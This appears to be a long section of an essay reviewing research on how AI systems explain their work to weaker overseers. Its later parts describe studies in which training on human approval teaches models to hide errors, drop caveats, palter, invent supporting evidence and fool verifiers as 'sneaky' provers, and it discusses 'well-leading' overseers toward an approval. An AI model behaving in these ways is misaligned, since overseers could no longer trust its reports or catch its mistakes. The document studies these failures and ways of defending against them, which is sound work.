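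Simplification could explain more of the silent omissions, which made up about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. An agent writing one page for a busy reader might keep the findings and cut the account of what it had read. But a one-page limit could have this effect for any reader.

To test this directly, researchers could let an agent finish a task, stop it before it writes the report, and then have the same model write two reports from the same transcript, one for an engineer who knows the system and one for a manager who doesn't program. Everything else, including the length limit, would have to stay the same. Both reports should come from one transcript because an agent that expected a less expert reader might also do less work, and the researchers could mistake the result for an effect of simplification.

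Suppose that the engineer's report mentions the unread files in 60 of 100 cases, and the manager's in 45. Writing for the manager would then account for a net loss of 15 disclosures. The engineer's report would still omit the unread files in 40 cases, and those omissions would need another explanation. The manager's reports could also turn out to mention them more often than the engineer's. Repeating the test without a length limit would show how much of any difference came from lack of space.

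The test should include technical warnings as well as simple facts such as the number of unread files. One of the defects in the security audit was a "non-expiring pre-signed statement download URL". A good explanation for the manager would say that anyone with the link can download a customer's statement, and that the link never stops working. A poor one would say that some download settings need attention, which is also easier to read than the original but gives the manager no reason to delay the release.

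## When does leaving out detail help an overseer, and when does it do harm?

A manager who doesn't program may learn more from two clear sentences about a security flaw than from an engineer's full report. Leaving out the rest does no harm if it wouldn't have changed her decision, and she may read the two sentences only because the rest is gone. But if the short version also leaves out the flaw, she would have been better off with the full report, even with only a small chance of finding the flaw in it. Choosing between a short text and a long one requires comparing the harm from a missing warning with the harm from a warning that the overseer overlooks.

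### Decision loss

Decision loss is the extra harm, averaged over all the cases that might arise, from basing a decision on an explanation instead of on the full information properly understood. An explanation that leads to the right decision today can therefore still have a high decision loss if it would lead to disaster in one of fifty similar cases.

Suppose an overseer approves or blocks AI systems, 2% of which are faulty. Approving a faulty system does 100 units of harm, blocking a sound one does 4, and correct decisions do none. One caveat, for example that the developer never tested the system on older machines, applies to every faulty system and to 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented.

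Out of 1,000 systems, 20 are faulty and 980 are sound. The caveat applies to the 20 faulty ones and to 98 of the sound ones, 118 in all.

If the explanations omit the caveat, the overseer can't tell the systems apart. Blocking them all would give a loss of 980 × 4 = 3,920 units, and approving them all would give a loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000. So she approves them all, with an average loss of 2.0 per system.

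If she always notices the caveat, she blocks the 118 systems it applies to. Each has a 17% chance of being faulty (20 out of 118), so approving one would cause about 17 units of harm on average, while blocking it causes about 3.3. Her only mistakes are blocking the 98 sound systems, which causes 98 × 4 = 392 units of harm, or 0.39 per system. Nobody knows anything more about these systems, so no explanation can reduce the harm below 0.39.

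Suppose the caveat is in a long text where she notices it 15% of the time. The average harm is 0.15 × 0.39 + 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.76. In a simple text that keeps the caveat, she notices it 90% of the time, and the average harm is 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.55. Decision loss is each average minus 0.39.

| Explanation | Expected harm per system | Decision loss | Share of decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
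| Caveat always noticed | 0.39 | 0 | 90.2% |
| Simple text with the caveat, noticed 90% of the time | 0.55 | 0.16 | 91.0% |
| Long text with the caveat, noticed 15% of the time | 1.76 | 1.37 | 96.8% |
| Caveat omitted | 2.00 | 1.61 | 98.0% |

The long text is complete, but it does almost as much harm as a text that omits the caveat. With these numbers, switching to simple texts would help as long as their writers kept the caveat more than one time in six. That threshold depends only on how often overseers notice caveats in each kind of text. If the overseer noticed the caveat in the long text half the time, the writers of simple texts would have to keep it more than 55% of the time.

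Ranking the options by the last column gives the opposite order from ranking them by harm. An overseer who acts on the caveat blocks 98 sound systems to stop 20 faulty ones. She makes more mistakes than an overseer who approves everything, but her mistakes do far less harm. Judging explanations by the share of correct decisions would therefore favor the one that omits the caveat.

### Perfect readers and limited readers

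A reader with unlimited time and skill would never gain from an omission, because she could ignore the extra detail and decide as she would have from the shorter version. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general form of this in 1951. He called one source of information a garbling of another if someone could produce it by deleting or blurring parts of the original, without learning anything more about the world. His theorem states that one source is a garbling of another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their goals and options, can expect to do at least as well with the original.

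A summary that only cuts and blurs a report is a garbling of it, but when two summaries are made from the same report, usually neither is a garbling of the other. One might keep the security warnings and cut the performance figures, while the other does the reverse. Which is better depends on the decision the overseer has to make, so the writer needs to know that decision to write the best summary.

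Blackwell's result assumes that reading takes no effort. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a well-meaning sender and a reader for whom processing information takes effort. They prove that full information is always best only if there is a single issue. With several issues, the sender can sometimes improve the reader's decision by withholding information on some of them so that the reader focuses on the others. In a companion paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), they identify the reports that such a reader would willingly read in full.

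These results assume a sender who wants the reader to decide well. A seller who has to disclose a defect can exploit the same limits on attention by hiding the defect among irrelevant details. Requiring disclosure of every caveat therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer will find the important one.

### A test with invented languages

In July 2026 researchers published an experiment on how much a weaker reader gains from a stronger model's summary. They had in mind an overseer who must decide whether to deploy a new AI system based on 10,000 pieces of automated research, too many to read. As a small-scale substitute for research, they invented 48 languages. Each had basic grammar rules, such as a word order and a plural ending, and rarer exceptions, such as a prefix used only when the sentence's object is an animal.

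Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) received a glossary and 100 translated phrases for each language. They worked out the grammar and summarised it within a length limit. A weaker model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then translated 40 new phrases using the glossary and a summary. In a second task, which is closer to an overseer's job, it judged whether a given translation was correct. Each wrong translation broke one grammar rule.

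With all 100 examples, Gemma translated 40% of the phrases correctly. With Opus's summary of at most 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it translated 43%, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it reached 50% and did better than with the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages, so the summary worked best as a guide to the examples.

Gemma also translated better with the summary than with the complete rulebook the researchers had used to build each language. To check whether this was because Opus had left out rules that Gemma would have misapplied, the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included. Gemma still translated better with the summary, so the advantage came from rephrasing the rules rather than omitting some. This is good evidence that a simpler text can help a weaker reader without losing content.

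Extra length made summaries less useful for translating but not for judging translations. Translation was most accurate with summaries of 150 to 200 tokens, depending on which model wrote them, and fell by 4 to 8 percentage points with longer ones. The researchers think the longer summaries contained the same rules in more words, which made them harder to apply. When Gemma judged translations, its accuracy rose to 77% and levelled off at about 300 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker model, could not use any of the summaries to translate, but it judged 64% of translations correctly with Opus's summary, compared with 51% with the glossary alone. An overseer who cannot do a task may therefore still be able to use an explanation to check it, though 64% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

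Being good at the task didn't make a model good at explaining it. Sonnet translated 93% of phrases correctly from the examples, and Opus 99%. But Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. In one language, Opus stated all five rules correctly in 145 tokens, while Sonnet got the word order wrong and thought the prefix for animals marked a singular object.

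When the researchers told Opus that the reader had a false belief about a rule, it corrected the belief in its summaries for 44 of the 48 languages. But when they told it that the reader already knew a rule, it left that rule out for only two, even though this would have made room for other rules.

### Conflicting evidence and rare findings

The researchers also gave some of the examples a random wrong word order, to imitate a body of research with errors. Opus often stopped stating a word order when the examples conflicted, but Sonnet kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong.

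Opus's seemingly more cautious behaviour would not necessarily help an overseer, because a summariser can avoid an unsupported claim and still hide the reason for doubt. In the language described above, with half the examples corrupted, Opus wrote that the subject, object and verb could come "in any order", although the language had a fixed order. Sonnet named the same wrong order as before and added "but flexible". Neither told the reader that the examples contradicted each other, which an overseer would need to know before relying on the summary.

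Below 150 tokens, all three models had to drop some rules, and Opus was best at keeping those that applied to the most examples. That is right for translation, where every phrase counts equally, but it could be wrong for safety. In the approval example, the caveat applies to only about 12% of systems, so a summariser that ranked details by how often they apply might cut it early, even though noticing it prevents most of the harm. The researchers similarly worry that a rare finding may be very important in safety research. They did not find that leaving out rare rules helped Gemma to translate, but they suggest that in other settings the most useful summary might omit rare rules that confuse the reader.

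Their experiment also assumed an honest summariser, and no human read the summaries. It shows that a short explanation can help a weaker reader a great deal, but not whether that explanation would keep a warning about a rare danger.

### Summaries that make bad sources look better

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, which used 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on subjects such as cancer treatment and vaccines. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them as fake, meaning that they contained false or misleading claims that could harm a viewer's health, and 10 as real. A language model then labelled each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of the transcript: the full text, a summary by another model, passages retrieved by a search tool, or sentences that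 a model had picked out as medical.

| Version of the transcript | Fake videos labelled real | Real videos labelled real | Average of the success rates for fake and real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 of 64 | 4 of 10 | 69% |
| Selected medical sentences | 9 of 64 | 6 of 10 | 73% |
| Retrieved passages | 14 of 64 | 7 of 10 | 74% |
| Summary | 32 of 64 | 8 of 10 | 65% |

The model accepted only one of the fake videos when it had the full text but half of them when it had summaries, which is a very large loss for a checker whose main job is to stop dangerous advice.

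The table also shows that the model accepted more of the real videos when it had less text. With the full transcript, it called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including six of the ten real ones. Compression clearly made the model more likely to accept a video as real, but it is less clear whether it made the model worse at telling real videos from fake ones. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives equal weight to real and fake videos, and two of the compressed versions scored slightly better there than the full text. With only ten real videos, these differences could easily be due to chance.

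Wake and colleagues found that words expressing certainty and words expressing doubt were both rarer in the summaries than in the originals. Conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I wonder" fell sharply, while formal ones such as "not necessarily" rose a little. Emotional language declined, and institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. The researchers suggest that these changes in style made fake videos seem more coherent and authoritative, but they did not test whether the changes caused the errors.

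Readers who can't judge the content of a claim often judge its source, and a summary can remove the signs they use, such as rambling that an editor would normally cut as padding. An overseer who reads a tidy account of a chaotic experiment has the same problem.

Selecting sentences changed the language very little but lost a lot of content. In a sample of eight videos, the model missed 653 of the 845 sentences that a researcher considered medically relevant.

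The two experiments are compatible. A few rules could replace 100 translated phrases because the phrases all followed them, and Opus knew that a weaker model would translate from its summary. In a video, testimonials, claims and asides each affect how far a viewer should trust it, so no short rule can replace them. The video study also used a small, old summarising model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, so a current model might preserve more.

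### Too many warnings

A writer can also do harm by including too many caveats. In the approval example, blocking a system makes sense only if the chance that it is faulty is greater than 1 in 26 (4 divided by 104). If the caveat applied to more than about 51% of sound systems instead of 10%, a system with the caveat would fall below that threshold, and the overseer should ignore the caveat even if she understood it. If the caveat applied to every system and, out of caution, she blocked them all, the harm would be 3.92 per system, almost twice as much as if she had never seen it.

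If an AI system adds "this may contain errors" to every report, the warning gives even an overseer with plenty of time no reason to treat one report differently from another. Useless warnings also take up attention that an overseer with little time needs for the useful ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one expert who reviewed papers by AI agents could not quickly tell which of the many stated limitations were important.

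It is harder to say how many warnings are too many. The language experiment found that extra length hurt performance in translation but found no harm in judging translations, and even its longer summaries were short compared with a security audit. Lipnowski and colleagues show that withholding information can help, but their model can't tell us how many caveats a tired reviewer will read. The best-supported conclusion is only that a caveat is worth including if it could change the decision and doesn't hide a more important caveat.

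### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Press officers' fear that caveats would put journalists off found little support. The evidence is also fairly reassuring about another argument for leaving caveats out, which is that they make people distrust the expert. Losing trust would matter because an overseer who stops believing a reliable adviser may ignore good advice later.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher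 or lower". Participants then rated their trust on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, but the verbal statement lowered both. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the source, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. The pattern was similar for migration figures, a more divisive subject, whatever people's prior views on immigration.

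The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw the range "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" after the 3.9% rate considered the rate more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

Readers should trust a number somewhat less when they learn that it is uncertain, but the verbal statement may have lowered their trust too much. The range for unemployment extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, and readers told only that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" may have imagined a much larger error.

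In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a figure for some participants, and for others they changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. They noticed that there was some uncertainty, but apparently not how much. In Bott and colleagues' study, readers likewise reacted to the label "caveat" even when the content was irrelevant. An overseer who responds this way will treat trivial and serious limitations alike, unless the explainer describes what each means for the decision.

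According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness raises trust when it reveals good news and lowers it when it reveals bad news. The caveats an overseer needs most are usually bad news, whereas a range around an unemployment rate is not especially bad news. Experiments with ordinary statistics like these may therefore underestimate how much trust an expert loses by disclosing such caveats.

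### The argument that openness can mislead

The philosopher Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further and denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, honest, sincere or transparent. He is concerned with cases where more information makes laypeople's beliefs less accurate.

In John's account, laypeople learn from scientists by assuming both that they should accept claims that meet scientific standards and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' claims to meet them. The second assumption is fragile because many people have an unrealistic picture of science. They may think, for example, that good scientists never cling to a theory, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until enough evidence arrives. If they see how scientists really work, they may wrongly conclude that the institutions have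 failed. In *Certainty and the Limits of Science*, John discusses a similar worry from Patrick Vallance, Britain's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic, that many people think of science as a set of finished facts.

John's main example is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, when private e-mails between climate scientists became public, including one that mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) writes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that on closer inspection the e-mails showed nothing like corruption or fraud, but that they looked damning to people who did not know how scientists talk among themselves.

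Admitting uncertainty can have the same effect, since people may take it as a sign of incompetence or a reason to do nothing. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that John accepts honesty as the default but thinks institutions should sometimes say what will lead people to true beliefs, even if it isn't strictly accurate. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because that will bring help. The villagers correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and save them. But John rules out "wishful speaking", which is making poorly established claims for purposes other than giving people accurate beliefs.

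Experts already sometimes leave out detail when they address the public. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists argue freely in seminars about the effects of trade agreements but keep the caveats out of public debate to avoid helping their opponents. Moore also cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argues that too much information about an expert's methods can make the results worse. A fund manager who has to explain each decision to a pension fund has an incentive to choose what the client will find reasonable instead of what will work best. Prat suggests judging the manager by results instead, but Moore points out that this fails when the decision has to come before the result. For example, nobody can wait a century to check a forecast of sea-level rise before acting on it. Overseers have the same problem if they would have to wait for an accident to find out whether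 a system was safe.

### Replies to John

Moore's main objection is practical. Well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't know about it, and it damages trust if they find out. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) similarly argues that trust begins to erode once people suspect that somebody is withholding information "for their own good". Climategate is a poor argument for secrecy because the scientists had not chosen to be open, and some of the e-mails discussed how to avoid requests for information.

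Moore adds that laypeople rarely judge experts alone. They rely on journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups who know enough to tell good practice from bad. AIDS activists, for instance, learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and may have improved the science. Openness can therefore be useful even if most people would misunderstand what it reveals, as long as someone they trust can interpret it. An overseer who can't read a test log may still benefit if an engineer has access to it.

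Figdor objects that well-leading is paternalistic. John rejects wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as a means to an end, and Figdor argues that the shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs the same way. She also says honesty doesn't require every detail, because a writer can be less precise, or present the same facts differently to different readers, without deceiving them. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, argues that holding a position of public trust gives experts strong duties of honesty and openness.

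A more basic objection to well-leading in oversight is that it assumes the expert is right and the only problem is getting others to agree. An overseer's job is to find out whether the expert is right. If an AI system slants its report to win approval for a sound system, it removes the check that would catch an unsound one, and it may be wrong about whether the system it built is sound.

The shepherd's lie also works only for a single decision. Hearing "a pack of wolves" leads the villagers to decide correctly whether to come, but misleads them if they must also decide how many people to leave behind to guard their own animals. An explainer rarely knows every decision that will depend on an explanation.

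John is still right that an accurate fact can mislead someone who doesn't know how to interpret it. Suppose a program fails 3 of its 2,000 tests, and the overseer believes that sound software never fails any. She might block it for no good reason. The explainer could hide the failures, or report them and add that all three concern a feature the customer doesn't use. She might approve the program today in either case, but only the second explanation would let her point out that the customer plans to switch that feature on next month.

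## Does training on the judgments of weaker overseers favour explanations without caveats?

What developers reward during training partly determines whether an AI system reports three failed tests or leaves them out. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Some use another AI model instead of human raters. If the raters know less than the language model, their choices could unintentionally teach it to leave out warnings.

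### How leaving out a caveat could pay

Selection against caveats would take four steps:

1. Raters prefer explanations that they can follow and that sound complete.
2. A caveat costs some approval, because it makes the explanation longer, harder or less confident.
3. Leaving the caveat out costs approval only if the rater notices the gap.
4. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, so the model drops the caveats whose absence raters overlook and keeps the rest.

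As an invented example, suppose including a caveat lowers the score a rater gives by 1 point out of 10, and a rater who notices that it is missing deducts 4 points. Leaving it out then raises the average score if raters notice less than a quarter of the time. An engineer who would notice 60% of the time deducts 2.4 points on average, so training on her ratings favours including the caveat. Training on the ratings of a layperson who would notice 10% of the time favours leaving it out, because he deducts only 0.4 points on average. The rater's expertise could therefore matter even if both raters dislike caveats equally.

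*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about raters who see only part of what happened. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error doesn't know whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If she takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide them.

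In general, training of this kind maximises the value a rater infers from what she sees, rather than the true value. Lang and colleagues show that if the resulting behaviour is not the best possible, the assistant must be making its work look better than it is ("deceptive inflation"), wasting effort on making a good impression ("overjustification"), or both. An assistant that overjustifies might fill the screen with needless logs, and an explainer might add useless caveats if raters like the look of caution. The problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves, because she can then work out what an omission implies. The proof doesn't cover assistants that directly choose what to tell the rater, as an explainer does, and these have even more opportunity to mislead.

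### What raters and reward models do with doubt

Laypeople agreed more with claims in texts that were easy to understand. This finding, called the easiness effect, suggests that raters prefer explanations they can follow. Measuring how much a caveat lowers an explanation's rating is harder, and researchers have mostly studied hedges instead.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined texts that human raters had compared. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters favoured plain statements. Readers treat plain statements as certain. In a quiz about capital cities, participants were willing to rely on an AI assistant's plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the assistant hedged, they chose to look up the answer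 about 90% of the time. A model that deletes a hedge therefore gains the reader's trust without claiming certainty.

The raters disliked hedges only slightly, but a reward model trained on such comparisons penalised hedged statements heavily. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models can differ from human raters in what they favour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons that tested for biases such as favouring long answers.

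The penalty for hedging persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning, so a good reward model should give unhedged wrong answers the lowest score. All five scored them higher than hedged wrong answers. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

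This bias is at least easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it before the model computed a score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. In the invented example, if the penalty for a caveat fell from 1 point to 0.2, leaving it out would raise the average score only if raters noticed the omission less than one time in twenty. Training on even the layperson's ratings would then lead the model to keep the caveat.

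But "I'm not entirely sure" is a general hedge. None of these tests measured how raters score a specific warning, such as "nobody tried this on the older machines", which might seem thorough to them. No published study appears to have measured how often raters notice when such a warning is missing.

Models seem to hedge less after RLHF. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, earlier versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 used hedges more often than emphatic phrases, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge gave some warning of an error. But 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong, so the absence of a hedge gave little reassurance.

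Well-placed hedges help overseers reject a model's wrong statements, which can also lower the model's approval. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged an AI partner's statements only where they knew the statements were wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. A developer who rewarded acceptance would have penalised these hedges. When the AI system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct statements, and the changes in acceptance were not statistically significant.

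### Rewarding customer satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested omission more directly, using a shopping assistant. The researchers gave the assistant each product's features but showed customers only the price. A larger language model played the customers and rated how satisfied they were. The researchers then compared the assistant before and after training on those ratings. The table shows what a small model, Llama-3-8B, said about the feature the customer had asked for.

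| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature: before and after training | Said it was unknown: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature unknown | 20.9% and 84.5% | 62.3% and 9.7% |
| Feature missing | 11.8% and 67.9% | 26.3% and 6.3% |

When the table didn't list the feature, the customer needed to hear that nobody knew whether the product had it. Training nearly eliminated this caveat. Measurements of the model's internal probabilities suggested that its claims no longer followed the facts, even though it had not become confused about them.

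Training also raised the frequency of paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8%. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. Paltering also became more harmful. On a scale from −1 for the worst purchase to 1 for the best, it lowered the value of customers' choices by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, more than any other misleading habit Liang and colleagues measured.

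This is fairly strong evidence that ratings from people who can't see the facts favour both omissions and false claims. But the raters in training were simulated, and the models were small and old. In two other sets of scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. Human labellers also agreed poorly about which answers were misleading.

### An early experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using one of two reward models. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a human judge's approval. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

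| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people approved: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with invented evidence or carefully chosen quotations from the story. The programs became harder to read, which seems to contradict the idea that training favours clarity, but the reward did not measure readability. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The researchers did not compare judges of different ability.

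Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in this set-up. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. The language model received 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000, and in 86–88% of cases this was too little to determine the answer. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full stories and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and training no longer raised reward while lowering correctness. They did not repeat the human tests, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

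They blame the original result on the missing text. However, in a control run that kept the new model and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the new model or another fix must explain part of the difference. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the reward model the facts. It better resembles the situation of an overseer who can't get those facts, but the control run suggests that even then training doesn't always make answers worse.

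### Prover-verifier games

If a weak judge's approval is easy to exploit, one remedy is to train the judge too. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions, and a smaller model (the verifier) estimates whether each one is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted this game to language models and grade-school mathematics to improve legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader can follow and check an explanation.

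The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards it for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, using an answer key, and the next round begins. The sneaky prover thus searches for errors that the verifier overlooks, and the verifier learns to catch them.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. In the game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved only about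 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover rewarded for correctness alone. The "legibility tax" in the title is this loss of accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game with verifiers of different sizes, which provides some evidence about how the judge's ability matters. In one variant, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and in early rounds this eventually drove the prover's accuracy below 20%. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attacks succeeded within the time allowed against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but some still fooled verifiers a thousandth of its size until the fourth round. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover remained accurate but its solutions were hard for people to check.

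These results support the claim that weaker judges are easier to exploit. They provide little evidence about caveats, because grade-school problems have definite answers and their solutions need hardly any caveats.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn an illegible solution into a readable one, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for correctness, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

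Kim and Lee's theorem describes an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, the translator responds as well as it can, and neither could gain by changing. The players are in such an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- Faithfulness: the translation always has the same final answer as the solver's solution.
- Completeness: the verifier gives a score of 1 to every faithful translation that is correct.
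- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution.

The proof shows that any failure would give one of the players a reason to change its strategy. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would produce it, and the verifier would do better by rejecting it. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it would do better by restoring that answer, because the reward is higher for every faithful translation than for any unfaithful one.

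On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover from the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The legibility tax therefore almost disappeared, although Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

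### What "faithful" leaves out

Kim and Lee define a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Suppose the solver concludes, "Install the update. It passed its tests, but nobody tried it on the older machines." The translator writes, "Install the update. It passed its tests." The answer is the same, so the translation counts as faithful. Dropping the caveat may even earn a higher reward, because when the solver's answer is correct, training favours the faithful translation that most convinces the verifier.

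Soundness may not prevent this either. Suppose one update works on every machine, while another, untested on older machines, will crash them. The translator's two sentences could describe either update. A verifier should accept them for the first update and reject them for the second, but it can't do both if it sees only those sentences. The theorem avoids this difficulty because its verifier also sees the original problem and can judge it perfectly. A less expert overseer who can't interpret the test log lacks that ability. An omission is therefore harder to catch than a wrong sum, because a wrong sum is at least visible in the explanation.

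### Rewarding what the reader can do

To protect caveats, developers would have to make the reward depend on them. One way is to take training cases where the developers know the truth and give the translation to a weaker reader, who must approve or block the update. The translator's reward is then the negative of the harm that the reader's decision would cause. Averaged over many cases, the translator with the highest reward also has the lowest decision loss, because the harm under full information is the same whatever the translator writes.

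The reward has to reflect how much harm each mistake does, because a reward that only counts correct decisions can favour omitting the caveat, as in the earlier example of approving AI systems. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a similar reward for answering questions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100.

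Liang's group had already tried rewarding the shopping assistant based on consequences, in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). When simulated customers rated the assistant immediately, training raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. When customers instead chose a product and learned whether it met their needs before rating the assistant, satisfaction and real value rose together. What customers learned about the outcome did not depend on what the assistant had said, so the assistant gained little from creating a false impression.

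If the translator is rewarded only for the reader's good decisions, it could learn to push the reader towards whatever decision it expects to be right (John's "well-leading"), and the reader would have no way to catch the translator's mistakes. The reward should therefore also depend on what the reader has learned. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests scoring a condensed version of a body of research by how well a separate AI agent can predict the original conclusions from it. To test whether the reader has learned the caveats, developers could ask it when the solver's advice would fail, and give the most weight to the most dangerous conditions. The reader should also be a model that took no part in the translator's training, since a translator and the reader it trained with may develop habits that nobody else would understand.

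### The errors that reviewers miss

In their main argument, Bowkis and colleagues extend the selection problem to AI agents that do safety research. They imagine agents helping to estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Much of this work has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Training on human feedback discourages the errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone.

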